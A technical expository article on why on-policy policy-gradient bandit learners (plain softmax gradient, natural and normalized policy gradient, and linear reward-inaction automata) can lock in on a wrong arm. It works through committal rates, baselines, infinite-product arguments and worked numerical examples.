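# Lock-in of on-policy policy-gradient bandits: when a learner commits to the wrong behaviour

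## The softmax gradient bandit and what it means to lock in

A multi-armed bandit is one of the simplest problems in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards rather than worked examples. At every step, the learner picks one of K actions, called arms, and receives a random reward from that arm's fixed distribution. Arm a has mean reward r(a). The learner does not know these means and sees only the reward of the arm it picked. The usual measure of performance is regret, the total reward lost by not always playing the best arm. If regret grows logarithmically with the number of steps, mistakes become rare, but if it grows linearly, the learner keeps making them at a steady rate.

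An arm with a poor record may just have had bad luck, and only more pulls can show whether it did. Classical bandit algorithms account for this uncertainty. The upper confidence bound method adds a bonus to the estimated value of arms with few pulls, and Thompson sampling keeps a probability distribution over each arm's mean and acts on random draws from it. The gradient bandit has no such mechanism. It keeps a probability for each arm, picks arms with those probabilities, and shifts the probabilities a little after each reward. It is attractive because the same rule still works when a large neural network produces the probabilities. *Small steps no more* (Mei, Dai, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) cites the fine-tuning of language models as one reason to understand the bandit case.

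An early preference for one arm can therefore reinforce itself. A few lucky rewards raise the arm's probability, so the learner picks it more often and gathers less and less evidence about the others, one of which may be better. Whether the learner ever discovers that another arm is better depends on seemingly minor details of the update.

### The policy and its update

The learner's policy π assigns each arm a probability. In the softmax form every arm has a real number θ(a), its logit, and

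π(a) = exp(θ(a)) / Σ_c exp(θ(c)),

where the sum runs over all K arms. Only differences between logits matter, since adding the same number to all of them leaves π as it was. As long as the logits are finite, every arm keeps some positive probability. That is the algorithm's entire supply of exploration.

At each step the learner samples an arm A from π and observes a reward R. It then changes the logits, using a learning rate η and a baseline b, a number that it subtracts from the reward and that does not depend on which arm came up:

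- the sampled arm's logit changes by η(1 − π(A))(R − b);
- every other arm's logit changes by −ηπ(a)(R − b).

The learning is on-policy, meaning that the policy is updated using actions sampled from that same policy. The update rule is gradient ascent on the expected reward. The slope of log π(A) with respect to the sampled arm's own logit is 1 − π(A), and with respect to the logit of any other arm a it is −π(a). Multiplying these slopes by the reward gives an estimate that equals the true gradient on average. With one state and no further structure, this is the REINFORCE algorithm that Ronald Williams published in 1992. We call it the "plain softmax gradient" to distinguish it from variants that behave differently.

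Each update leaves the sum of the logits unchanged. When R − b is positive, the sampled arm's logit rises by as much as the other logits fall in total, and when it is negative, the reverse happens. *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (Lattimore, 2026) states this as a conservation law, under which logits that start at zero always sum to zero.

The steps also shrink as the policy nears a corner, where almost all its probability is on one arm. When an arm with probability 0.99 is sampled, its logit moves by only a hundredth of η(R − b). Natural policy gradient divides the sampled arm's reward by its probability and moves the logit by a full-sized step even near a corner, and it can go on sampling a wrong arm forever.

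### The expected update and the flat corners

To see where the rule pushes on average, take one arm a and go through the cases. With probability π(a) the learner samples it, and its logit moves on average by η(1 − π(a))(r(a) − b). With probability π(c) the learner samples some other arm c, and the logit of a moves on average by −ηπ(a)(r(c) − b). Adding up the cases gives

expected change in θ(a) = ηπ(a)(r(a) − r̄), where r̄ = Σ_c π(c)r(c)

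is the mean reward of the current policy. The baseline has vanished. It enters once with weight −π(a)(1 − π(a)), from the steps on which a came up, and once with weight +π(a)(1 − π(a)), from all the other steps.

So an arm rises on average when its expected reward is higher than the policy's current expected reward. *Does Stochastic Gradient really succeed for Bandits?* (Baudry, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) gives an equivalent condition, that an arm rises only if its gap to the best arm is smaller than the policy's current expected loss per step. A mediocre arm therefore rises on average for as long as the policy's expected reward is lower than that arm's, which is one way a wrong favourite can emerge without bad luck.

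The factor π(a) shrinks the expected logit updates of rare arms. Suppose three arms give rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0 and have probabilities 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5, so the policy's average reward is 0.46. In units of η, the best arm's logit rises by 0.1 × 0.54 = 0.054 in expectation, and the second-best arm's by 0.4 × 0.44 = 0.176. The second-best arm's logit rises about three times as fast because the learner samples that arm more often. The expected change in the best arm's logit is never negative, but its probability relative to a particular rival's can still fall for a while.

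At an exact corner, the expected change is zero for every arm, because all arms but one have π(a) = 0 and the remaining arm has r(a) = r̄. This is true whether the remaining arm is the best of the K or the worst. Standard theory for stochastic gradient methods guarantees convergence to a stationary point, where the gradient is zero, if the learning rate decays suitably. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (Mei, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) calls this an "extremely weak guarantee" for bandits. A learner that converged to the worst arm would satisfy it.

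Expected reward is linear in the probabilities, so a learner near one of these wrong corners can always raise it by moving probability to a better arm, and the gain is proportional to the amount moved. But the algorithm updates logits, and when an arm's probability is tiny, even a sizeable change in its logit barely changes that probability. Expected reward is therefore nearly flat in the logits near a wrong corner.

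Noise is not much help in getting off the plateau. One might hope that random updates would jolt the learner loose, but Mei and colleagues prove that the average squared size of the sampled gradient is at most a constant times the probability left over for the arms other than the leading one. Near a corner the jolts fade along with the pull. (They put this to good use, since it also allows the algorithm to work with a learning rate that never decays.)

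A lecture course at the University of Edinburgh asks students, as a bonus question, what happens if the policy starts out deterministic, with probability 1 on some arm A. The learner always samples A, and because 1 − π(A) and every other π(a) are zero, the update never changes any logit. A softmax policy with finite logits never reaches that state, so questions about lock-in concern how close to deterministic the policy gets and how long it stays there.

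### A better arm with one per cent

A two-armed example without reward noise illustrates the mechanism. The incumbent, the arm that currently has most of the policy's probability, gives a reward of 0.5 and has probability 0.99. The better arm gives a reward of 1 and has probability 0.01. The incumbent's logit is therefore higher by ln 99, about 4.6. Lock-in depends on how each step changes this gap.

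| Baseline | Arm that comes up | Share of steps | Change in the incumbent's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (b = 0) | incumbent | 99% | +0.01η |
| none (b = 0) | better arm | 1% | −1.98η |
| mean reward (b = 0.505) | incumbent | 99% | −0.0001η |
| mean reward (b = 0.505) | better arm | 1% | −0.9801η |

In the upper half of the table, where there is no baseline, pulling the incumbent raises its logit by η × 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005η and lowers the better arm's by the same amount, so its lead widens by 0.01η. Pulling the better arm raises that arm's logit by η × 0.99 × 1 and lowers the incumbent's by the same amount, so the lead shrinks by 1.98η. On average the lead shrinks by 0.01 × 1.98η − 0.99 × 0.01η = 0.0099η per step. The expected update therefore favours the better arm, but only because of rare, large corrections, while 99% of the actual updates favour the incumbent.

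Those corrections may take a while, since the chance of going a hundred steps without sampling the better arm is about 37%. With η = 1, such a streak cuts the better arm's probability from 1% to about 0.5%, which doubles the average wait for the next sample. The decay then slows, and the next halving takes about two hundred more steps without a sample. The committal rate is the speed at which an arm's probability approaches 1 if only that arm is sampled, and it is low for the plain softmax gradient. If the learner instead samples the better arm on the first step, that arm's probability jumps from 1% to about 7%. Two learners with the same starting point can therefore differ greatly after a hundred steps solely because they first sampled the better arm at different times.

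Subtracting the policy's mean reward, 0.99 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.505, makes every step move the policy toward the better arm. The incumbent's reward is slightly below this baseline, so each time the incumbent is sampled, its logit drops by 0.00005η and the better arm's logit rises by the same amount. When the better arm is sampled, the incumbent's logit lead shrinks by 0.9801η, about half as much as without the baseline. The average reduction is still 0.0099η per step, because the baseline cannot change the expected update.

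The common claim that on-policy learning gives no positive signal to unsampled actions is true only for some baselines. With b = 0 and positive rewards, every sample of the incumbent lowers the unsampled arm's preference. Setting b equal to the incumbent's reward leaves that preference unchanged, and setting it higher raises the preference. In practice, and in the Edinburgh course, the baseline is the running average of past rewards. After a learner has sampled the incumbent for a long time, that average is very close to the incumbent's reward of 0.5, so the upward push nearly disappears.

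The push also doesn't depend on the reward of the arm that receives it. If there were a third arm, also at 1% but with zero reward, sampling the incumbent would raise or lower its probability by exactly as much as the better arm's. The learner discovers that an arm is good only by sampling it. Until then, the baseline only determines how the arm's probability changes.

The level of the rewards matters in a similar way. If we add 4 to both rewards, so that the arms pay 4.5 and 5, the gap between them stays the same. Without a baseline, the lead still closes by 0.0099η per step on average, but a sample of the incumbent now widens it by 0.09η, nine times as much as before, and a sample of the better arm closes it by 9.9η. Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) built much of their analysis in *Beyond variance reduction* on such differences, and found that for natural policy gradient the choice of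 baseline alone can determine whether a learner is certain to end on the right arm.

### Three ways of settling on one arm

A successful learner eventually stops trying other arms, so concentration on one arm is not a fault in itself. Concentration can mean three different things.

Permanent lock-in means that, with positive probability, the learner samples a wrong arm forever. Most runs of such an algorithm may do well, but some fraction of them never recovers.

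Temporary lock-in means that the learner stays near a wrong corner for longer than the training run but would eventually leave. The definition depends on the length of the run, so the same trajectory can count as locked in over a million steps and as merely slow over a billion. If the policy is used as it stands when training stops, the practical result is the same as in permanent lock-in. The difference matters when choosing a remedy, because training for longer eventually fixes temporary lock-in but not permanent lock-in.

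A learner settles correctly if its probability of choosing the arm with the highest mean reward goes to 1. "Correctly" refers only to the reward the learner trains on. If that reward is a poor measure of what the designers wanted, the highest-reward arm may be an exploit, a behaviour that scores high without doing the intended thing. Settling on the exploit then counts as correct, and an algorithm guaranteed to converge to the best arm will converge to the exploit.

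These cases are hard to tell apart from a single run. In all of them, the learner picks the same arm nearly every time, the gradient is close to zero, and the reward curve is flat. If the learner leaves a wrong corner, the lock-in was temporary, but if it hasn't left yet, we can't tell from the run whether it will. Telling the cases apart requires knowing the neglected arms' expected rewards or having a theorem about the algorithm.

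The simulations in *Small steps no more* illustrate temporary lock-in. They used a four-armed bandit with mean rewards 0.2, 0.05, −0.1 and −0.4 and a little Gaussian noise, with ten runs of a million steps at each of four learning rates. With η = 1 and η = 10, all runs quickly converged to the best arm. With η = 100, one run in ten was still far from it at the end, and with η = 1000, three in ten were, with the policy almost always choosing a wrong arm. One run at η = 100 made almost no progress for a long stretch and then recovered, and the paper's theory predicts that the others would eventually recover too. These learning rates are far larger than usual, so the fractions are weak evidence of how common the problem is in practice.

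*Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (Mei, Dai and colleagues, 2021) compares the plain softmax gradient with natural policy gradient and with normalized policy gradient, which rescales each gradient to unit length. With exact gradients, all three reach the best arm, but the shortfall in expected reward shrinks exponentially fast for the two variants and only as 1/t for the plain method. With on-policy samples, the two variants have a positive probability of locking in permanently on any arm, while the plain softmax gradient does not lock in permanently. That comparison assumes positive rewards without noise. *Small steps no more* proves that the plain method also recovers with noisy, bounded rewards and any constant learning rate, provided that no two arms have the same mean.

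Lock-in under the plain softmax gradient is temporary but can be very long. Baudry and colleagues point out that once the best arm's probability becomes too small, recovery may take exponentially long even with exact gradients, so a plateau does not require sampling noise, although permanent lock-in does. In most of their simulation runs, the policy either converged to the best arm at a rate of 1/t or was still neglecting it when the run ended.

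## When an algorithm can sample one wrong arm forever

Permanent lock-in means that some runs never leave a wrong arm, so we can check an algorithm for it by calculating the probability of such a run. The calculation is easy when rewards have no noise, so that arm a always gives reward r(a). Mei and colleagues assume this throughout their comparison of the plain, natural and normalized gradients. They also assume that every reward is positive and at most 1, and by default they use no baseline.

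### From a streak to an infinite product

Take a run in which the learner samples only arm a. Without reward noise, nothing in this run is random: the learner makes the same observation at every step, and the update rule fixes the next policy. Write π_t(a) for the probability of arm a at step t of this run. The learner picks a at step 1 with probability π_1(a). If it does, it picks a again at step 2 with probability π_2(a), and so on. Therefore

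P(arm a at every step) = π_1(a) × π_2(a) × π_3(a) × …

Every factor is below 1, so the product falls with each step. If its limit is zero, the learner is certain to try another arm eventually; otherwise, the limit is the share of runs that never do.

To see which happens, let u_t = 1 − π_t(a), the probability that the learner leaves arm a at step t. The logarithm of the product is the sum of ln(1 − u_t). Since ln(1 − u) is never larger than −u, an infinite sum of the u_t drives the product to zero. In the other direction, ln(1 − u) is at least −2u as long as u is no more than one half. If the sum of the u_t is finite, the u_t must eventually fall below one half, and from then on the remaining factors multiply to a positive number. The finitely many earlier factors are positive too. So the learner can sample arm a forever exactly when

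Σ_t (1 − π_t(a)) is finite.

Knowing that the policy approaches arm a is therefore not enough to tell whether the streak can last forever. If u_t = 1/(t + 1), the product after T steps is 1/(T + 1), which goes to zero. If u_t = 1/(t + 1)², the product goes to one half. The policy converges to arm a along both streaks, but every learner eventually breaks the first, while half of the learners never break the second.

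The calculation can start from any policy the learner might reach, so it also covers runs that explore for a while and then get stuck.

### The committal rate

The committal rate is a shortcut that avoids summing a series for every algorithm. Mei and colleagues define the committal rate κ of an algorithm on arm a as the supremum of the exponents α for which t^α × (1 − π_t(a)) stays bounded along a run that samples only a. If 1 − π_t(a) shrinks like 1/t², then κ = 2. If it shrinks exponentially, κ is infinite, and if it doesn't shrink at all, κ = 0. The value can depend on the rewards and the starting logits as well as on the update rule.

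Their main theorem is that an algorithm can be certain to converge to the best arm only if κ is at most 1 for every suboptimal arm that starts with positive probability. If κ is greater than 1 for some such arm a, then for any α between 1 and κ, 1 − π_t(a) is at most C/t^α for some constant C. The sum of C/t^α over all t is finite because α is greater than 1, so the infinite product of π_t(a) over t is positive. This product is the probability that the learner samples a forever, in which case its policy converges to the wrong arm.

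The proof does not use gradients or their variance, whereas the usual analysis of stochastic gradient methods assumes that the variance of the gradient estimate stays bounded. NPG violates that assumption, since its estimate has an average squared size of Σ_a r(a)²/π(a), which grows without bound as any arm's probability goes to zero. Unbounded variance does not by itself explain NPG's failures, because with a suitable baseline NPG can be certain to find the best arm while its variance stays unbounded. The important factor is how fast the algorithm commits to whatever it happens to be sampling.

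A committal rate κ above 1 proves that an algorithm can lock in, but when κ = 1 we have to check whether the sum of 1 − π_t(a) is finite. For example, κ = 1 both when 1 − π_t(a) shrinks like 1/(t ln t) and when it shrinks like 1/(t (ln t)²). The sum is infinite in the first case, so the streak must end, but finite in the second, so the streak can last forever.

### The plain softmax gradient

The plain softmax gradient sits on this line. Take two arms and no baseline, and let the learner sample only arm a. Each step raises the logit of a by ηr(a)u_t and lowers the other logit by the same amount, so the lead of a grows by 2ηr(a)u_t. The odds against a, u_t/(1 − u_t), equal exp(−lead), and each step multiplies them by exp(−2ηr(a)u_t). When u_t is small, this is nearly the same as adding 2ηr(a) to 1/u_t. After many steps, then,

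1 − π_t(a) ≈ 1/(2ηr(a)t).

Because the steps shrink near the corner, the other arm's probability decays as 1/t without any extra logarithms. So κ = 1, the sum of these probabilities is infinite, and the learner must eventually try the other arm.

Mei and colleagues prove that, for any number of arms and a learning rate of at most 1, a single step can lower 1 − π_t(a) by at most 4.5 × r(a) × (1 − π_t(a))². This prevents 1 − π_t(a) from decaying faster than 1/t, and lock-in depends only on whether it can. They also prove that it can decay as fast as 1/t, though their proof uses a learning rate chosen specially at each step.

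The two-armed example with the better arm at 1% shows how weak the guarantee can be. The incumbent's reward is 0.5 and η = 1, so 1/u_t starts at 100 and grows by about 1 per step. The chance of going T steps without sampling the better arm is then about 99/(99 + T). After a hundred steps it is about one half, compared with 37% if the better arm's probability stayed at 1%. After a thousand steps it is 9%, and after ten thousand 1%. The chance goes to zero, so every learner eventually samples the better arm, but it falls so slowly that the average waiting time is infinite.

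The infinite sum implies that the learner will not sample one wrong arm forever. Recovery requires a separate proof that the learner makes good use of its samples of the other arms.

### Natural policy gradient

NPG estimates the reward of the sampled arm as r(a)/π(a) and the reward of every other arm as zero, then adds η times these estimates to the logits. The estimates are correct on average, but each time the learner samples arm a, its logit rises by ηr(a)/π(a) and the other logits stay the same. This increase is at least ηr(a), however close π(a) is to 1. After t − 1 samples of a in a row, the logit of a has therefore risen by at least ηr(a)(t − 1) relative to the others. The odds against a have shrunk by a factor of at least exp(ηr(a)(t − 1)), so 1 − π_t(a) falls exponentially and κ is infinite.

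In this example, two arms start with equal probabilities. The wrong arm gives a reward of 0.5 and the better arm gives 1. With η = 2, η times the wrong arm's reward is 1. The table shows a run that samples only the wrong arm.

| Step | Wrong arm's logit lead | Wrong arm's probability | Chance that the streak includes this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 0.881 | 0.440 |
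| 3 | 3.14 | 0.958 | 0.422 |
| 4 | 4.18 | 0.985 | 0.416 |
| 5 | 5.19 | 0.994 | 0.413 |
| all later steps | grows by about 1 per step | approaches 1 | 0.412 |

In about 41% of runs the learner samples the wrong arm at every step and never learns the other arm's reward. This figure and the others for this example come from direct calculation, not from the paper. The paper proves a general lower bound, which for two evenly matched arms is exp(−e^x/x) with x = ηr(a). At x = 1 the bound is only 0.066. The bound is lower partly because it ignores the division by π(a), which makes the early steps larger, but that alone would lower the figure only from 0.41 to about 0.30. The rest of the drop comes from rough inequalities in the proof, mainly replacing a sum by an integral.

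The 41% does not depend on the better arm's reward, because the learner never sees that reward in those runs. A similar calculation shows that a learner that picks the better arm first stays with it forever with probability 98%. Overall, the learner never leaves the arm it pulls first in about nine runs out of ten.

In the remaining runs, dividing by the probability can let one sample of a neglected arm reverse the whole policy. Suppose the learner picks the wrong arm at step 1 and the better arm at step 2, when the better arm's probability is 0.12. The better arm's logit then jumps by 2/0.12, or about 17, and the wrong arm's probability falls below one in a million. Such a reversal helps when the neglected arm is the better one and does equal damage when it is the worse one. Over all runs, about 42% end on the wrong arm, which is not much better than choosing by coin toss.

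More arms make things worse. With ten arms, an even start and η times reward equal to 1 for each, the first arm sampled gains 10 in its logit, because its reward is divided by 0.1. The other nine arms then share a probability of about 0.0004, and the chance that the learner ever samples any of them is below 0.1%. In effect it picks an arm at random and keeps it. (The rewards can't all be exactly equal if one arm is best, but small differences hardly change the numbers.)

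Smaller learning rates help a great deal. In the two-armed example, cutting η from 2 to 0.2 lowers the chance of sampling the wrong arm at every step from 41% to about 0.2%. That chance stays positive for any η, and a run can also lock in after sampling both arms for a while, so the total failure rate at η = 0.2 is at least about 0.2%. Still, failure can be very rare even when a theorem proves that it has positive probability.

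Mei and colleagues prove two general results about NPG. For every arm, even the worst, the policy converges to that arm with positive probability. There is also a positive probability that the best arm's probability goes to zero while the learner samples only wrong arms, without necessarily settling on one. The same product applies to this second result, with the combined probability of all the wrong arms in place of π_t(a). Committal rates describe streaks on a single arm, so they don't directly cover a learner that moves between two wrong arms and never tries the third.

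### Normalized policy gradient

The normalized gradient also has an infinite committal rate, for a slightly different reason. Plain softmax gradient steps shrink near a corner because the gradient shrinks there, and rescaling the gradient to unit length removes this effect. If the learner samples arm a repeatedly, the arm's logit rises by at least η/√2 each time, and 1 − π_t(a) falls exponentially. Mei and colleagues conclude that the policy has a positive probability of converging to any given arm.

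If rewards are positive and there is no baseline, normalization also makes the update depend on which arm was sampled but not on the size of its reward. When the learner samples arm a, the plain gradient's component is (1 − π(a))r(a) for that arm and −π(c)r(a) for each other arm c. Dividing by the length of this vector cancels the common factor r(a), so a reward of 0.01 has the same effect as a reward of 1.

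With two arms, each sample moves the lead by √2 × η toward the sampled arm. From an even start, the learner is therefore equally likely to commit to either arm, whatever their rewards. The exact normalized gradient instead raises the best arm's logit by η/√2 at every step. Mei and colleagues calculate that the sampled version changes that logit by η(π(best) − π(other))/√2 on average. This is negative whenever the best arm is behind, so the average update favours whichever arm is already ahead. The sampled update is biased as well as prone to overcommitment, because dividing a random vector by its own random length changes its average direction. NPG also locks in, even though it has no such bias.

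### How far the assumptions matter

The assumption of positive rewards is an assumption about rewards relative to the baseline. With positive rewards and b = 0, sampling an arm always raises its probability, which keeps a streak going. If we subtracted 1 from every reward, so that all of them were zero or negative, sampling an arm would never raise its probability. The lock-in results therefore apply to updates that reinforce whichever arm the learner samples.

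NPG and the normalized gradient can fail even without noise, so neither has a general guarantee for bounded rewards, which include noiseless rewards as a special case. But the plain gradient's success without noise need not carry over to noisy rewards, and Mei and colleagues describe the noiseless setting as a significant limitation. Their convergence proof also uses a learning rate proportional to the length of the true gradient, which a learner could not compute. *Small steps no more* later removed both restrictions.

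The results extend to small batches. If the learner draws B actions from the same policy before each update, the chance that all of them are arm a is π_t(a)^B. The infinite product becomes the old one raised to the power B, so it stays positive if it was positive before. In the two-armed NPG example, a batch of eight lowers the chance of an unbroken streak from 41% to about 0.08%. As before, this figure excludes runs that lock in after some mixed batches. Mei and colleagues also extend the committal rate to problems with many states, where it describes a whole deterministic policy and equals the rate in the state where commitment is slowest.

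### A necessary condition that is not sufficient

A low committal rate does not guarantee success. For example, an algorithm that never changes its logits has a committal rate of zero for every arm, so it passes the test, but it keeps its starting policy forever.

A less trivial example is NPG with a baseline larger than the best arm's reward. Every reward is then below the baseline, so sampling an arm lowers its logit. A streak on any arm makes that arm less likely to be sampled, and κ is again zero. But this also applies to the best arm, so the policy never settles and wanders among the arms forever. Mei and colleagues call these two behaviours staying and wandering.

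To succeed, an algorithm must commit slowly to wrong arms and also move toward the best one. Mei and colleagues left open which condition is both necessary and sufficient. They conjecture that, when an algorithm has the same committal rate on the best arm and on some wrong arm, converging at a polynomial rate requires that rate to be above 0 and at most 1. The argument has a gap because the committal rate describes a run in which the learner samples only one arm, while a real learner switches between arms.

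### Speed against certainty

NPG and the normalized gradient, the faster methods with exact gradients, are also the ones that can lock in permanently with sampled gradients. Mei and colleagues prove that, under two conditions, this speed and the risk of lock-in are linked.

One condition is that the algorithm is "optimality-smart", meaning that after any number of steps, no sequence of samples gives the best arm a higher probability than sampling the best arm every time. The other is that the committal rate on the best arm equals the committal rate on at least one wrong arm. This second condition represents an algorithm with no outside information about which arm is best. If such an algorithm sees only rewards from one arm, it has no reason to commit to the best arm faster than to a wrong one.

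Under these conditions, an algorithm that is certain to converge to the best arm cannot have a positive probability of converging faster than 1/t. Suppose it does converge faster, so that its shortfall in expected reward shrinks like 1/t^α for some α greater than 1. The shortfall is at least Δ × (1 − π(best)), because every wrong arm's expected reward is at least the reward gap Δ below the best arm's. So 1 − π(best) shrinks at least as fast as 1/t^α. Because the algorithm is optimality-smart, 1 − π(best) must shrink at least as fast in a run that samples only the best arm, so κ is at least α on the best arm. By the other condition, κ is then also greater than 1 on some wrong arm, and the learner can sample that arm forever.

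The condition on equal committal rates matters because an algorithm with unequal rates can be both certain to find the best arm and exponentially fast. NPG does this when its baseline lies between the rewards of the best and second-best arms. It then raises the best arm's probability whenever it samples that arm and lowers the probability of any other arm it samples, so its committal rate is infinite on the best arm and zero on the rest. But choosing such a baseline requires knowing the best arm's approximate reward. The policy's own mean reward is a more realistic baseline. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) proves that with this baseline and a suitable learning rate, NPG is certain to find the best arm and converges at a rate of 1/t when rewards are noisy and bounded.

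The abstract of the 2021 paper presents the trade-off as binding on any "uninformed" algorithm, but the theorem's optimality-smart condition excludes some of them. For example, a learner could keep a uniform policy until it has sampled every arm once, then raise the logit of the best one by 1 at every step. It samples from its own policy and has no outside information. Without noise, one sample of each arm is enough to identify the best, so this learner is certain to find the best arm and converges to it exponentially fast. The theorem does not apply because the learner is not optimality-smart. If it happened to sample only the best arm, its policy would stay uniform.

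It is also doubtful that NPG itself meets the condition, although it does according to the paper's appendix. With two arms of rewards 1 and 0.9, an even start and η = 1, sampling the best arm twice gives it a lead of about 3.1. Sampling the wrong arm and then the best arm gives the best arm a lead of about 5.3, because the second reward is divided by a smaller probability. NPG's failure follows directly from the infinite product, whether or not NPG meets the condition. But the trade-off is best read as a limit on updates that adjust the policy a little after each sample and keep no other memory. The main example is the plain softmax gradient with a modest learning rate.

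Memory helps less when rewards are noisy. Classical bandit theory shows that regret must then grow at least logarithmically for any algorithm that does well across all bandits, so the average shortfall per step can't shrink faster than about 1/t. That limit comes from having to estimate rewards. Without noise, one sample of each arm reveals its reward, and the trade-off arises because the same policy is used both to choose samples and to store what was learned from them.

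### Random seeds and the best of several runs

Reinforcement learning results often vary widely between runs that differ only in their random seed. Mei and colleagues suggest that permanent lock-in partly explains this. Trust region policy optimization (TRPO) and proximal policy optimization (PPO), two widely used algorithms, descend from natural policy gradient (NPG) and also tend to take large steps. If such algorithms are fast because they commit quickly, some of their runs must commit to the wrong behaviour, and researchers will need to run them with several seeds.

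This is plausible, but the paper does not test it experimentally, and neither algorithm is the plain NPG that the theorem covers. Both normally use a baseline, which changes the committal rate, and both limit how far the policy can move in one update. Variation between seeds could also have other causes, such as slow plateaus that a longer run would have escaped.

The same theory gives a reason for running an algorithm several times and keeping the best run. If each run has a probability p of sampling the best arm forever, then n independent runs all miss that outcome with probability (1 − p)^n. To make this at most δ, we need

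n = ln(1/δ) / ln(1/(1 − p)),

which grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ. Mei and colleagues prove in this way that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the best of O(log(1/δ)) runs of NPG or of the normalized gradient converges to the best arm exponentially fast. They point out that this may beat the plain gradient in practice, since being certain to recover is of little use to a learner stuck on a plateau for the whole of its training.

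The O(·) hides the size of p, though. In the two-armed NPG example, p is about 0.49, and seven runs are enough for a 99% chance of success. With the ten nearly equal arms, p is about 0.1 and we need 44 runs, although ten pulls could have given us the same information. The paper's lower bound on p shrinks exponentially with the number of arms when they all start with equal probability, so the number of runs it guarantees to be enough is far larger.

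The starting policy matters even more. Suppose every run starts with the wrong arm at 99% and the better arm at 1%, with rewards of 0.5 and 1 and η = 2 as before. Under NPG, each sample of the wrong arm cuts the better arm's probability by almost two thirds, so a run has only about a 1.6% chance of ever sampling the better arm. It would take about 290 runs to be 99% sure that at least one does. Repeated runs are a good remedy for bad luck during training, but they help less with a bad starting policy because every run begins with it.

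## The same failure in learning automata

Researchers studied permanent lock-in before policy-gradient methods existed. In the 1950s and 1960s, mathematical psychologists modelled an animal choosing between two responses as a learner with a probability of making each one. Engineers used the same kind of model for learning automata, programs that choose actions at random and adjust the probabilities after each success or failure. One of these models can settle on the wrong response forever. Norman (1968) worked out how likely that is in *On the Linear Model with Two Absorbing Barriers*, 24 years before Williams published REINFORCE.

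### The reward-inaction rule

Rewards here are successes or failures, so an arm's mean reward r(a) is its success probability. Under the linear reward-inaction rule, when the sampled arm a succeeds, its probability moves a fixed fraction γ of the way to 1:

π(a) ← π(a) + γ(1 − π(a)).

After a success, the rule multiplies the probability of every other arm by 1 − γ, and after a failure it changes nothing. Norman studied this rule because researchers had often suspected that an unrewarded choice had no effect on an animal's later choices. Narendra and Thathachar (1974) report in *Learning Automata* that Shapiro and Narendra later arrived at it independently in engineering.

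On average the rule moves in the right direction. With two arms, adding up the possible outcomes of a step gives

expected change in π(best) = γΔπ(best)(1 − π(best)),

which is positive everywhere except at the corners. The trouble comes from the size of the individual steps. When the learner's policy gives arm a probability π(a), a small change in that probability changes the arm's logit lead by 1/(π(a)(1 − π(a))) times as much. A success therefore raises the lead by about γ/π(a). That is exactly the step that natural policy gradient (NPG) takes for a reward of 1 with η = γ, so for small steps the two rules are nearly the same algorithm.

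### Corners without noise

At a corner, the learner samples only one arm, and a success moves that arm's probability by γ × 0. The corner is therefore absorbing, meaning that a learner that starts there stays there. A learner that starts anywhere else never reaches a corner exactly, because each success only multiplies the other arm's probability by 1 − γ. But Norman proves that it converges to one of the two corners with probability 1, and that it switches between arms only finitely many times, so it eventually samples the same arm forever.

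As with the plain softmax gradient, the noise fades near a corner, so the usual theorems about noise driving a process away from an unstable resting point don't apply. Lamberton, Pagès and Tarrès (2004), in *When can the two-armed bandit algorithm be trusted?*, call the wrong corner a "noiseless trap". The noise has to vanish there because any remaining noise would push a probability below 0 or above 1.

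### Any fixed step can fail

Suppose the better arm starts with probability x and the learner samples the wrong arm at every step. After k successes the better arm's probability is x(1 − γ)^k, which shrinks so fast that its sum over all steps is finite. By the infinite-product test, the streak can last forever. Lamberton and colleagues put the chance of ending on the wrong arm at no less than

(1 − x)^(1/(γ r(wrong))).

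With equal starting probabilities, γ = 0.1 and a wrong arm that succeeds 40% of the time, the bound is 0.5^25, or about 3 in 100 million. It is weak because it counts only unbroken streaks.

Norman's bounds cover all the runs. For two arms with the same step size, the chance of ending on the wrong one lies between two values of the expression

(e^(c(1−x)/γ) − 1) / (e^(c/γ) − 1),

one for each of two constants c that depend only on the ratio of the arms' success probabilities. If the better arm succeeds twice as often as the wrong one, the constants work out to about 1.59 for the lower bound and 1.26 for the upper. The table gives the resulting ranges.

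| Step γ | Chance of ending on the wrong arm, better arm starting at 50% | Same, better arm starting at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 17–22% | 97% |
| 0.1 | 0.03–0.19% | 85–88% |
| 0.01 | below 10⁻²⁷ | 20–28% |
| 0.001 | smaller still | below 0.001% |

For small steps the expression is close to e^(−cx/γ), so the failure chance depends on how many steps' worth of probability the better arm has at the start. A step of 0.1 is quite safe from an even start and terrible when an incumbent already holds 99%. (Lamberton and colleagues also give an upper bound, but it shrinks only in proportion to γ. For the even start with γ = 0.1 it comes to 49%, against Norman's 0.19%.)

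Small steps make learning slow. If the success probabilities are 0.8 and 0.4 and the learner follows the average update, it needs about 11,500 steps at γ = 0.001 to raise the probability of choosing the better arm from 1% to 50%.

Engineers at first missed the failure. Narendra and Thathachar call a scheme optimal if its expected rate of failures tends to that of the best action, and ε-optimal if a suitable choice of parameters can bring the rate within any ε > 0 of the best action's. They write that researchers originally reported reward-inaction to be optimal and later found it to be only ε-optimal. The practical difference is that no single step size is good enough for every problem, because the step size needed for a given tolerance depends on the success probabilities, which the learner doesn't know.

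An obvious repair is to make each failure lower the sampled arm's probability and raise the others'. A corner then no longer holds the learner if its arm ever fails, but the best arm usually fails sometimes too, so the learner also leaves the right corner. Narendra and Thathachar describe this reward-penalty scheme only as expedient, meaning better than choosing at random. A gentler use of failures can work. In *A penalized bandit algorithm*, Lamberton and Pagès prove that a version with a penalty reaches its target even though the noiseless trap is still there.

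### Which decreasing steps are safe

The other repair is to shrink the step over time. Lamberton and colleagues call the algorithm infallible if it has no chance of converging to the wrong arm from any starting probability strictly between 0 and 1, and fallible if it has some chance. Their main example is the step sequence

γ_n = C/(C + n),

and they prove that it is infallible exactly when C ≤ 1/r(wrong).

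The infinite-product test gives the same threshold. Along a streak on the wrong arm, the better arm's probability after n steps is on average x times the product of the factors 1 − r(wrong)γ_k. The logarithm of that product is close to −r(wrong) times the sum of the steps, and the steps add up to about C ln n. So the better arm's probability shrinks like

1/n^(C r(wrong)).

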